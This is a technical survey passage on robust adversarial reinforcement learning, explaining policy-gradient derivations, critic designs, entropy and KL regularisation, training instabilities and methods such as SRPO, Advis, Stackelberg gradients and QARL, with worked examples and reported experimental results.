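Each player has a single weight. The agent takes the long step with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the adversary pushes from behind with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−ω)). Both weights start at zero, so p = q = 0.5 and the expected return is (4 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.75.

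The agent's score is 1 − p = 0.5 for a long step and −p = −0.5 for a short one. Each of the four outcomes has probability 0.25, so

∇_θ J = 0.25 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.125.

For the adversary, the score is 0.5 for a push from behind and −0.5 for a push from the front:

∇_ω J = 0.25 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.375.

With a step size of 1, the agent's parameter θ rises to 0.125 and the adversary's parameter ω falls to −0.375. The probability of a long step rises to 53.1%, and the probability of a push from behind falls to 40.7%. The agent's return would have risen to 1.77 if only θ had changed, but it falls to 1.61 because ω changed too.

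At the equilibrium of this game, the agent takes the long step only 20% of the time, the adversary pushes from behind 40% of the time, and the return is 1.6. The agent's gradient step was correct for the adversary it had faced, but it moved the agent away from its equilibrium policy.

### Joint and separate critics

The formulas above use a joint critic Q(s, a, b), which takes both actions as inputs. Many implementations instead give each player its own critic. The agent's critic estimates Q(s, a), the average of Q(s, a, b) over the adversary's actions, and the adversary's critic estimates Q(s, b), the average over the agent's actions. Each player then treats the other as part of the environment.

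If the separate critic is accurate for the current opponent, the gradient is still correct on average, because the agent's score does not depend on b. Separate critics also work with ordinary single-agent code and do not require a player to observe its opponent's actions.

The drawback of a separate critic is that its values become outdated when the opponent changes. In the example, the agent's critic learns a value of 2 for the long step and 1.5 for the short one while q is 0.5. If the adversary then shifts to q = 0.3, the true values become 1.2 and 1.7. Until the critic adjusts, it ranks the two steps in the wrong order and the agent's gradient has the wrong sign. A joint critic stores the four payoffs 4, 0, 1 and 2, which are still correct, and averaging them over the adversary's new policy immediately gives the right values.

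In longer games a joint critic also goes out of date, because its values depend on what both players do later, but old data can still be used to update it. Given s, a and b, the reward and the next state depend only on the dynamics, so a stored record (s, a, b, r, s′) remains valid after the players' policies change. The target r + γQ(s′, a′, b′) uses next actions from the current policies. If a record omits b, its r and s′ still reflect the old adversary's behaviour, so replaying it partly trains the agent against an outdated opponent. Separate critics are therefore safer with fresh episodes than with a large replay buffer.

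Separate critics can still work. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used them with soft actor-critic to train a simulated robot claw to turn an object by 180°, while an adversary added disturbances of up to 0.6 of the normal command range to each joint. The two players took turns, with 20,000 episodes of training each. Against the learned adversary, the agent kept its high reward for disturbances of up to 0.6, whereas ordinary soft actor-critic failed between 0.2 and 0.6. Both failed above 0.8. This comparison measures the effect of adversarial training as a whole, not the effect of the choice of critics.

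### Actions as functions of noise

Soft actor-critic uses the critic's slope with respect to the action as well as its values, while the score-function gradient uses only the values. The policy draws noise ξ from a fixed distribution and computes the action as a differentiable function a = f_θ(s, ξ). A common choice is a = m_θ(s) + σ_θ(s)ξ, where a network outputs the mean m and spread σ, followed by a function that squeezes the result into the permitted range.

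The distribution of ξ does not depend on θ, so the gradient can move inside the average, and the chain rule gives, for a fixed critic and state,

∇_θ E[Q(s, f_θ(s, ξ), b)] = E[∇_θ f_θ(s, ξ) ∇_a Q(s, a, b)].

The first factor is the effect of the weights on the action, and the second is the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the estimated return. An adversary with action b = g_ω(s, ζ), where ζ is its own noise, uses the gradient −E[∇_ω g_ω(s, ζ) ∇_b Q(s, a, b)].

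This noise-based estimator often has much lower variance than the score-function estimator. For example, if Q(a) = −(a − 1)² and a = m + ξ, with m = 0 and ξ standard normal, the true gradient with respect to m is 2. Single-sample estimates from both methods have this mean, but the noise-based estimate, 2 − 2ξ, has a variance of 4, while the score-function estimate, −(ξ − 1)²ξ, has a variance of 30. However, the noise-based estimator requires continuous actions and a critic with accurate slopes. A critic may predict returns well and still have inaccurate slopes for actions that the players have rarely tried.

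Without noise, the formula becomes the deterministic policy gradient of DDPG. Kamalaruban and colleagues apply it to mixed actions, where the system combines the agent's action a and the adversary's action b and executes ā = (1−δ)a + δb. The reward and next state depend on a and b only through ā, so both players can share one critic Q(s, ā). By the chain rule, the agent's gradient is multiplied by 1−δ and the adversary's by δ, with opposite signs. At δ = 0.1 the agent's factor is nine times the adversary's, but the adversary does not learn nine times more slowly in their experiments because their optimiser divides each gradient by its own recent size, which largely cancels constant factors.

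### Entropy and KL terms

With entropy regularisation, the agent maximises the average of Q(s, a, b) − α ln π_θ(a | s). The gradient has two parts, one from the change in probabilities and one from the change in the logarithm itself. The second is −α E[∇_θ ln π_θ], which is zero. The score-function gradient in a state is therefore

E[∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s) (Q(s, a, b) − α ln π_θ(a | s))].

In effect, each action receives a bonus that is larger for rarer actions. The noise-based version replaces ∇_a Q with ∇_a Q − α ∇_a ln π_θ. Soft actor-critic's formula also contains the term −α ∇_θ ln π_θ, which averages to zero.

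An adversary can have an entropy bonus too. It maximises −Q − α ln π_ω, so its future entropy must be subtracted in the critic whose value it minimises. The targets published by Jian and colleagues add the bonus with the same sign for both players, which, taken literally, would make the adversary avoid states in which it later acts at random.

A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to a reference policy π_ref. Suppose it pays (1/η) KL(π_ω ‖ π_ref), where η is the coefficient of risk aversion in the entropic risk measure. Its gradient becomes

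E[∇_ω ln π_ω(b | s) (−Q(s, a, b) − (1/η) ln[π_ω(b | s)/π_ref(b | s)])].

The penalty discourages actions that the adversary takes more often than the reference policy does, and a larger η weakens the penalty. The repulsion term, which rewards the agent for distance from the adversary, has a different gradient, derived in a later section.

In the stepping game, both extra terms are zero for the first step if the reference policy is 50–50, since all probabilities are equal. They matter from the second step, where a penalty with η = 1 shrinks the adversary's step from 0.400 to 0.309. An entropy bonus with α = 0.1 shrinks the agent's step from 0.0091 to 0.0060, and one with α = 1 reverses it, back towards equal probabilities.

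### A multi-agent case: strategic risk aversion

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti et al., 2026) uses exactly these two terms to train agents that cooperate. Agents that learn together often rely on each other's habits and fail with new partners. In the paper's method, SRPO, each agent trains with an adversary that takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return, but a KL penalty discourages it from departing from the real partner's current policy, so it acts like a plausible bad partner instead of an arbitrary saboteur.

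Let V(s) be the agent's expected return from state s, plus α times its own entropy and 1/η times the adversary's KL divergence at each step. The agent maximises V and the adversary minimises it. Qu and colleagues prove a policy-gradient lemma for each player. With entropy and KL written out, and without the constants that average to zero, the lemmas are:

∇_θ V(s) = 1/(1−γ) × E[∇_θ ln π_θ(a | x) (Q(x, a, b) − α ln π_θ(a | x))]

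∇_ω V(s) = 1/(1−γ) × E[∇_ω ln π_ω(b | x) (Q(x, a, b) + (1/η) ln[π_ω(b | x)/π_partner(b | x)])]

The state x is drawn from the states visited when the agent plays with the adversary, with step t weighted by (1−γ)γᵗ. These weights sum to one, and the factor 1/(1−γ) makes the expression equal to the earlier sum over time. The proof differentiates the Bellman equation, which shows that the gradient at s equals a local term plus γ times the expected gradient at the next state. Substituting this repeatedly gives the sum. Each player follows the gradient for its own policy, the agent by ascent and the adversary by descent.

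Unlike the lemma, SRPO omits the KL term from the agent's objective, on the grounds that the term does not contain the agent's weights. This omission is exact in a one-round game. In a longer game, the agent's actions influence which states come next, and so how large the KL term will be in those states. The lemma accounts for this because its Q includes the future KL terms.

Qu and colleagues also prove that gradient steps converge to a unique equilibrium in one-round, two-player games, provided that αη is large enough relative to the smallest probability that any policy can assign to an action. But that probability shrinks quickly as α falls or η rises. For two identical players with two actions each, the condition requires an entropy weight α of at least 2.2 times the range of the payoffs. At that weight, no player chooses either action more than about 61% of the time. The theorem therefore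 covers only very random play and does not guarantee convergence in experiments with an α of 0.1 or less.

A worked example in the paper shows why caution about a partner can help. Two robots push an object towards a target that requires a total force of 1. Each loses half the squared shortfall plus half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each supplies an average force of 1/3, partly relying on the other. A risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner pushes less. At αη = 1 each supplies 0.4, which is the best force for both if they push equally. With still more risk aversion, they push too hard and their scores fall again.

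The experiments compared SRPO with ordinary PPO, in which agents train together without adversaries. The first task was a kitchen game on a small grid, where two agents share the reward for delivering onions but each is penalized for its own movements. In all 30 runs, PPO ended with one agent avoiding movement while the other did the work. Two idle agents from different runs achieve little when paired. With SRPO (η = 10, α = 0.1), both agents contributed, and they did about as well with new partners as with their training partners.

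In a pursuit game, SRPO performed slightly worse with familiar partners but much better with new partners and a new opponent. Training also took roughly twice as long for the same number of interactions. Qu and colleagues applied SRPO to pairs of language models that debate school mathematics problems, and the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. Each of these settings had only one training run, so the larger gains could be partly due to chance.

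### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

A KL penalty restrains an adversary by comparing it with another policy. For an adversary that applies forces, the more natural restraint is the size of the force. Morimoto and Doya's disturber paid g²w² for a push of size w, and the designer had to choose g. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, remove this parameter by having the players compete over a ratio:

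J₁/J₂ = (expected discounted cost) / (expected discounted squared disturbance).

The agent minimises the ratio and the adversary maximises it. Taking the logarithm changes neither player's best reply and turns the ratio into a difference, ln J₁ − ln J₂. The gradients are

for the agent: ∇_θ J₁ / J₁,

for the adversary: ∇_ω J₁ / J₁ − ∇_ω J₂ / J₂.

The agent's gradient formula ignores that the agent's behaviour affects J₂ by changing the states to which the adversary reacts. With this simplification, the agent's update has the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training and differs only in step size. The adversary's gradient is the difference between the relative changes in the cost and in the squared disturbance. If pushing harder raises the squared disturbance by 10%, the adversary benefits when the cost rises by 15%, but does better by pushing less when the cost rises by only 5%.

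Under this rule, the adversary's best policy can be to do almost nothing, which weakens the analogy with H-infinity control. Suppose the system has a cost of 0.5 without a disturbance, and a squared disturbance D raises it to 0.5 + 2D. The ratio of cost to D is then 2 + 0.5/D, which grows without limit as D approaches zero. The pure ratio rewards a strong disturbance only where cost rises faster than D, for example because a push makes the robot fall.

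The implementation avoids this extreme because Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator for numerical safety, which amounts to using the ratio (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1). In the example, this ratio rises from 1.5 at D = 0 to 1.75 at D = 1 and 1.9 at D = 4, so the adversary now gains by pushing harder. If the undisturbed cost is 10 instead of 0.5, the ratio falls from 11 to 6.5 and 3.8, and the adversary again does best by doing nothing. The method has no explicit trade-off parameter, but the added constant acts as one, and its effect depends on the units of cost and force.

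Lee and Lee implement the method with DDPG. A joint critic Q(s, a, w) estimates the future cost, and a second critic Q(s, w) estimates the future squared disturbance. The algorithm uses the critics' batch averages for J₁ and J₂ and treats them as constants when it computes the gradients. Lee and Lee compared the method with six alternatives, using 20 random seeds each, on a cart that balances either one pole or two linked poles. The tests replaced the learned adversaries with a constant sideways force or altered masses. The table gives the mean cost (lower is better).

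| Poles | Test | Ratio method | Lowest-cost alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| Two | Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| Two | Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Two | Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Two | Average over nine mass settings | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force) |
| Two | Light lower pole, heavy upper pole | 6.17 | 1.65 (replaced actions) |
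| One | No force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| One | Force of 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |
| One | Worst mass setting | 16.67 | 11.78 (random masses) |

With two poles, the ratio method had the lowest cost at every force. At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for five of the alternatives. At a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, the method's lead was barely larger than chance variation. Averaged over the mass settings, its lead over training with random forces was within chance variation. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, it did clearly worse than training with replaced actions.

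With one pole, the ratio method never had the lowest cost, although the gap between it and the best alternative was usually small enough to be due to chance. Lee and Lee suggest that restraint helps most where an unrestrained adversary would wreck training. The form of the ratio may also help explain the result. A fall ended the episode with a penalty of 10 only in the two-pole task, so only there could a slightly stronger push cause a sudden jump in cost.

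The comparison with RARL also varies the update schedule along with the ratio. RARL's players took turns of ten episodes each, while the ratio method updated both players at every step, so part of the difference between the methods may come from the schedule.

### A robust gradient without a trained adversary

Importance sampling estimates the expected return of one policy from episodes recorded under another. It weights each episode by the ratio of its probability under the first policy to its probability under the second. The unknown dynamics, which also dropped out of the policy gradient, appear in both probabilities and cancel, leaving a product of policy ratios.

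Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use importance sampling to train an agent against false observations. Their method, Advis, estimates the return the agent would earn under attack from episodes recorded without one. It first calculates how far an attack could move the agent's actions. The agent's network outputs the mean of a bell-shaped distribution of actions, and Advis uses an established technique to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on that mean for all false observations within the permitted range.

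For each recorded action, the method then selects a mean within these bounds. If the action was better than average, it takes the mean furthest from the action, which makes the good action as unlikely as possible. Otherwise it takes the nearest mean, which makes the bad action as likely as possible. For example, let the bounds be −0.2 and 0.3 and the recorded action 0.4. The method uses −0.2 if the action was good and 0.3 if it was bad. The resulting probabilities define a worst-case policy π_wc. Each episode receives the weight

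W(τ) = ∏ π_wc(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t),

where π_old is the policy that recorded it, and the estimated return under attack is the average of W(τ)R(τ). Differentiating gives a score-function gradient once more:

average over episodes of W(τ) R(τ) Σ_t ∇_θ ln π_wc(a_t | s_t).

The bounds are functions of the agent's own weights, so this gradient trains the agent's network directly. The second policy is only a formula, with no weights to train, and it never acts in the simulator. The algorithm adds the robust objective to the ordinary PPO loss. Depending on the version, it either maximises the estimated return under attack or penalises the gap between that return and the normal one. No version was best on every robot.

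Importance sampling becomes unreliable over long episodes. If each of 20 steps has a ratio of 0.8, the weight is about 0.01, and if each has a ratio of 1.25, it is about 87. A few episodes can then dominate the average. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, gradually widen the range of the attack during training, and test estimators that divide by the sum of the weights.

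Dividing by the sum of the weights also helps with a problem in how π_wc is constructed. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate only if the target is a probability distribution, and π_wc generally is not one, because its mean depends on the action being evaluated. For a policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, bounds of ±0.5, and a task in which the middle half of the actions are good, the "probabilities" of π_wc add up to 1.24. Over ten such steps, the average weight would be about 8.5 instead of 1. This may be partly why the estimators that divide by the sum of the weights generally did better in the tests, especially under the strongest attacks.

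The method also evaluates each action by its advantage for an unattacked agent. An adversary that learns from whole episodes can find sequences of small errors that are harmful only in combination, and π_wc may miss them.

To test for this, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent. The table shows the average return under the most damaging attacker, after two million training steps for every method. "Trained adversary" is the better of two methods that alternate between training an agent and training an adversary.

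| Robot | Advis, no attack | Advis, worst attack | Trained adversary, worst attack | Best of three other methods, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 1,934 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 869 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 1,624 | 543 |

Advis had the highest return under the worst attack on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, its lead over the next-best method was negligible compared with the variation between episodes. On Walker2d, when the average included more than the worst 2% of attackers, a method that only penalises abrupt changes in the policy did better. Advis's protection also reduced its performance without an attack. On Hopper, its return was then 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the penalty method.

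The short training may have put the alternating methods at a disadvantage, since such a method had ten million steps in the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues. Advis's saving in computation is clearer. With similar batch sizes, it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, while the two alternating methods took 2.1 and 3.9 times as long.

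## Why joint training becomes unstable, and methods that steady it

Each player's policy gradient is correct for the opponent it has just faced, but two correct steps taken together can carry both players away from equilibrium. This happens even when each player controls a single number. Let the agent choose u, let the adversary choose v, and let the agent's payoff be uv, so that the equilibrium is u = v = 0. The agent moves u up the payoff's slope, which is v, and the adversary moves v down its slope, which is u. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

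u ← u + 0.1v and v ← v − 0.1u.

Squaring and adding the new values gives 1.01(u² + v²), so the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step. The pair spirals outwards, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. While u is positive, the adversary lowers v until it is negative. The agent then lowers u until it is negative too, and the adversary starts raising v again. A smaller step size h slows the spiral but cannot stop it, because the growth factor, 1 + h², is always greater than 1. If the players take turns, so that v responds to the new u, the growth stops but the circling continues.

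Damping makes the pair converge. Suppose each player also pays a cost for its distance from zero, which adds a pull of strength 0.2 back towards zero:

u ← u + 0.1(v − 0.2u) and v ← v − 0.1(u + 0.2v).

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, so it shrinks by about 3%. At this step size, damping weaker than about 0.05 would not be enough to shrink the distance.

Entropy regularisation has the same effect. In the game that Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) study in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, the agent maximises and the adversary minimises

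J + α₁H(π_θ) − α₂H(π_ω),

where α₁ and α₂ are the two players' temperatures. Suppose each player picks left or right, and the agent wins ¼ if the choices match and loses ¼ otherwise. If the players pick left with probabilities ½ + u and ½ + v, the expected payoff is exactly uv. Near u = 0 the slope of the agent's entropy is about −4u, so a temperature of 0.05 provides the damping of 0.2. Here the damping does no harm, because the equilibrium is already random play. In most games it also shifts the players away from the equilibrium.

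### Adversaries that are too strong

Training can also fail because the adversary's problem has no solution. In the system x′ = 0.5x + w, the state x halves at each step unless the adversary applies a push w. As in Morimoto and Doya's method, the adversary's reward per step is x² − g²w², where g sets the penalty for pushing. A steady push w holds the state at x = 2w and gives a reward of (4 − g²)w² per step. If g is below 2, this reward is positive and the total grows without limit.

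For a larger g, the Bellman equation gives the adversary's best total. If that total is px² from state x, then

p = 1 + 0.25pg²/(g² − p).

This equation has a solution with p < g² only if g is at least 2. Starting from x = 1, the total is 1.33 without pushes, 1.42 at g = 3, and 1.68 at g = 2.1.

When g is too small, gradient ascent leads the adversary straight to instability. For example, if g = 1.9 and the adversary pushes in proportion to the state, w = Lx, its total payoff from x = 1 rises from 1.33 at L = 0 to 1.88 at L = 0.3 and 6.7 at L = 0.49. The payoff becomes infinite at L = 0.5, where the state no longer decays.

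The threshold also depends on the agent. If the agent's control made the state shrink to 0.4 of its value per step instead of 0.5, the threshold for g would fall from 2 to 1.67. An adversary that is too strong for an agent early in training can therefore be manageable for a trained one. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, note that in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. Such an adversary biases the recorded experience and can make the final policy less robust. They add a constraint to keep the system stable during training.

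### Alternating updates on linear systems

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined RARL's alternating scheme on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. One of their examples has a single state x. With signs simplified, the agent applies a command kx, the adversary applies a push Lx, and

x′ = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15L)x.

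The agent's cost per step is (1 + k² − 2.07L²)x². The first two terms penalize the size of the state and the agent's own effort, and the third subtracts the adversary's penalty for pushing. The equilibrium is k = 5.50 and L = 0.88.

The first failure starts from k = 4.6 and L = 0. Without a disturbance, this policy is stable because the state shrinks to 0.63 of its value at each step. With k frozen, training the adversary raised L until the system became unstable, even with exact gradients and a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. This happens because the state stops decaying at L = 2.47 while the adversary still earns 9.5x² per step, so the total it can earn has no maximum.

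The second failure starts from k = 6.6. Training found the adversary's finite best reply, L = −2.56, but when the agent then trained against this frozen adversary, it destabilised the system. The adversary's penalty is now 13.6x² per step, and crediting it to the agent makes the agent's cost (k² − 12.6)x², which is negative for k below 3.55. As k falls towards 2.92, the state decays more slowly, so the agent is credited with more of these penalties. This incentive exists only when the adversary's penalty is credited to the agent, as in Morimoto and Doya's payoff but not in RARL.

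Zhang and colleagues found a starting condition and an update rule that together guarantee convergence. The starting policy must be robustly stable, meaning that any disturbance adds less to the agent's costs than the adversary pays for it. In the example, the worst-case ratio between the two (in square roots) is 1.33 at k = 4.6 and 0.95 at k = 6.6, so only k = 6.6 qualifies. The update rule has two loops:

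1. Freeze the agent, reset the adversary to L = 0 and train it until it reaches its best reply.
2. Take one small gradient step for the agent against that reply, then return to step 1.

Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how much the state varies. The proof shows that the agent stays robustly stable throughout training and converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as 1/N after N agent steps. It assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs, exact gradients, sufficiently small steps and an adversary trained to completion in every round.

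A designer who has only an ordinary stable policy can first adjust k to bring the worst-case ratio below 1. After this adjustment, the run from k = 4.6 converged even when the players alternated single steps. In other simulations with a robustly stable start, single-step and simultaneous updates usually worked, but some schedules with several adversary steps per agent step failed. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of actor-critic learning, again for linear-quadratic systems.

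None of these assumptions hold for walking robots controlled by neural networks. Of the four remedies described below, only the Stackelberg gradient has a convergence guarantee for joint training, and that guarantee is local.

### Langevin noise

Gradient methods can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate this with the payoff θ²ω² − θω, which the agent maximises over θ and the adversary minimises over ω. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but both gradients are also zero everywhere on the curve θω = 0.5. The payoff there is −0.25, its lowest possible value, so the agent could do better by changing θ in either direction. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient ascent-descent with very small steps ends on this curve whenever it starts with θω above 0.5.

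Their method, MixedNE-LD, adds random noise to the weights of both players:

θ ← θ + h∇_θ J + σ√(2h) ξ

ω ← ω − h∇_ω J + σ√(2h) ξ′

Here h is the step size, σ sets the noise level, and ξ and ξ′ are fresh standard normal noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. In theory, it searches for a mixed equilibrium, a pair of probability distributions over network weights, instead of a single best pair of networks. In practice, each player takes several noisy steps against a frozen opponent, and the algorithm moves that player's weights partway towards the average of the weights from those steps.

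The accompanying theorem shows that two noisy steps from a point on the curve θω = 0.5 lower the product θω on average, which is a much weaker result than convergence. With σ = 1, h = 0.1, θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.489. At σ = 0.01, the level in the researchers' simulation of this game, the same calculation gives a fall of only about 0.0000005, although the full algorithm did escape the curve. The theorem also does not cover the distance from (0, 0), which the noise by itself increases.

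Noise does not stop the cycling either. In the game uv, the noise averages out, so the mean values of u and v still spiral outwards. The extragradient method fixes this by taking a trial step, measuring the gradient there, and applying that gradient from the original point. With a step size of 0.1, it shrinks the squared distance from the solution of the game uv by about 1% per step. But in the game with the curve of false solutions, the extragradient method gets trapped just as ordinary gradient methods do.

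Kamalaruban and colleagues tested MixedNE-LD on eight simulated robots with DDPG and mixed actions at δ = 0.1. They compared it with the original alternating updates and with an extragradient method, using five seeds and 500,000 training steps. MixedNE-LD was generally the most robust to changed masses and friction, and it succeeded on InvertedPendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. However, they tried 24 combinations of settings per robot for MixedNE-LD and only six for each of the other methods.

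In a further experiment, the researchers removed the adversary, kept only the noise in the agent's updates, and used one inner step instead of up to 15. These agents were about as robust as those from the full method, and training them took the same amount of computation as ordinary DDPG. Much of the benefit may therefore come from noisy weights rather than the adversarial game.

### A gradient that includes the adversary's response

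In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best reply. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this order suits robust control, because engineers fix the agent's policy before it meets its test conditions.

Let J be the agent's return, J_adv the adversary's objective, and ω*(θ) the adversary's best reply to the agent's weights θ. When θ changes, the agent's return changes both directly and through the reply:

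dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dω*/dθ) ∂J/∂ω.

The second term is missing from the ordinary gradient. To find dω*/dθ, note that at a best reply the adversary's own gradient is zero: ∂J_adv/∂ω = 0. This must stay true as θ changes, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero:

∂²J_adv/∂θ∂ω + (dω*/dθ) ∂²J_adv/∂ω² = 0.

Solving for the response gives

dω*/dθ = (∂²J_adv/∂θ∂ω)(−∂²J_adv/∂ω²)⁻¹.

The matrix may not be invertible, so the algorithm first adds λI to it, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. If λ is very large, the extra term shrinks toward zero, leaving the ordinary gradient.

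In the game uv, where J_adv = −uv, the mixed derivative of J_adv is −1 and its second derivative with respect to v is zero. The extra term is therefore −u/λ, which damps the agent's movement. With λ = 5, its strength is 0.2, as in the earlier example, but it acts only on the agent. In the long run, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step with λ = 5 and about 9% with λ = 1. Anticipating the adversary's reply steadies the game without rewarding randomness.

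Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's objective so that it does not make the task impossible. Their adversary maximises

−κ × (the agent's return) + (1 − κ) × (the best return any policy could achieve).

A third learner, the oracle, estimates the best achievable return by training against the current adversary. At κ = 1 the game is zero-sum. At κ = 0.5 the adversary maximises the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The adversary then gains nothing by setting an impossible task, because the oracle fails too. In each round, the algorithm records episodes in which the agent and the oracle each play against the adversary, updates the agent with the full derivative, updates the adversary, and retrains the oracle.

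Under the convergence guarantee, which comes from earlier work on Stackelberg learning, updates that start close enough to a local equilibrium converge to it if the objectives are smooth and the adversary's best reply is well defined. The guarantee does not ensure that training gets that close. The derivative also requires second derivatives for every pair of weights, so the computation grows with the square of the network's size.

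In one test, the agent had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. Under zero-sum training with three adversary updates per agent update, the adversary learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations. After that, the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With κ = 0.5 and the Stackelberg gradient, the agent learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane. It also earned much more reward than the alternatives across levels of aggressiveness it had not met in training.

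That comparison changed both the objective and the gradient. A second task, landing a spacecraft with delayed controls, separated their effects. With the objective fixed at κ = 0.5, the Stackelberg gradient gave steadier training and less variation between runs than ordinary updates. The objective also mattered, since agents trained at κ = 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, while those trained at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Both tasks are small, and each result comes from five training runs.

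### A curriculum on the adversary's rationality

Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), the method of Reddi and colleagues, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually makes it more rational. At temperature α, the adversary chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q/α). When both players choose this way, each responding to the other's actual policy, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. This equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperatures approach zero.

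The stepping game from the previous section illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the agent is fully rational and only the adversary has a temperature. At α = 20, the adversary pushes from either side almost equally often, and the agent's best policy is to always take the long step. It then earns 1.8 on average, but a rational adversary could reduce its return to 0. At α = 1, the agent takes the long step 28% of the time and guarantees itself 1.44. As α approaches zero, these figures approach 20% and 1.6, the most it can guarantee.

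QARL manages the temperature through a probability distribution. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from the distribution.
2. Train the adversary at each temperature with the agent frozen.
3. Train the agent at each temperature with the adversary frozen. Both policies receive the temperature as an input.
4. Shift the distribution towards a target with a mean of 0.001, but only as far as the agent's average return stays above a chosen threshold and the change remains small.

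The temperature therefore falls while the agent performs well and stays the same or rises when it performs poorly. Reddi and colleagues proved that the optimal policies of the game with entropy terms form a quantal response equilibrium, but not that training finds those policies. The damping from the adversary's entropy also fades as the adversary's temperature approaches zero.

The researchers compared QARL with earlier methods on 15 simulated tasks, with ten seeds each and deliberately strong disturbances. The table gives the percentage change relative to ordinary soft actor-critic. In the first test, they trained a new adversary against each finished agent. In the second, they used no adversary and changed properties such as mass and friction.

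| Method | New adversary | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7 | +10.1 |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6 | +20.0 |
| CAT | −18.0 | +11.7 |
| Force curriculum | −14.7 | −3.3 |
| QARL | +4.2 | +48.7 |

Against a new adversary, every method except QARL did worse than soft actor-critic, which had trained without one. Reddi and colleagues attribute this to the strong forces, which they say hindered learning. Strong forces favour a method like QARL that introduces the adversary gently, so the ranking might differ with weaker ones.

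The force curriculum uses QARL's automatic schedule but applies it to the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. Its poor results suggest that a gradual start alone does not explain QARL's advantage. In a maze with a side wind, however, the force curriculum was the only competing method whose agent sometimes reached the goal in winds stronger than those in training. The QARL agent, a four-legged robot, learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood winds four times as strong.

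### Scheduled and adaptive strength

Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, increases the adversary's strength linearly on a fixed schedule. The schedule is simple, but the adversary keeps getting stronger even if the agent falls behind. In the comparison above, CAT made agents more robust to changed conditions than soft actor-critic did, but it had the worst result against a new adversary.

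Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (A2P) adjusts the strength during training instead. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) introduced it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*. It uses mixed actions and changes the adversary's share δ in three steps:

1. Measure the distance d between the agent's action a and the adversary's action a′.
2. Compare d with a moving average of earlier distances.
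3. Raise or lower δ by an amount that depends on the difference.

The direction of the change is unclear. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack should weaken when the adversary's action is close to the agent's, but their formula does the opposite, raising δ when d falls below the moving average.

They also proved that, for a fixed agent policy, repeated Bellman updates converge to the correct values under attack, and that choosing better actions according to those values improves the policy. Neither theorem covers the joint training of two networks while δ changes.

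The experiments compared A2P with ordinary soft actor-critic and a fixed-strength adversary on four robots, with five seeds each. During training, A2P's returns were close to soft actor-critic's on most robots, while the fixed adversary lowered returns. On every robot, A2P also did best overall across 121 combinations of mass and friction, and was more robust than a version that picked δ at random.

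One result makes it less clear that adaptation is responsible. A smoothing factor controls how slowly the moving average changes. At a factor of 1, the average stays at its initial value of zero, so the published formula can only lower δ, towards no adversary. On Hopper, this setting still gave a return of 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 with false observations, compared with 3,043 and 2,621 for the best setting. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviations, which were about 500 to 800.

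### Later comparisons

Work since 2025 has mostly built on QARL. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied QARL's rationality curriculum to a four-legged robot that must avoid an obstacle steered by an adversary. The robot succeeded three times as often as one trained with RARL, apparently 39% of the time compared with 13%.

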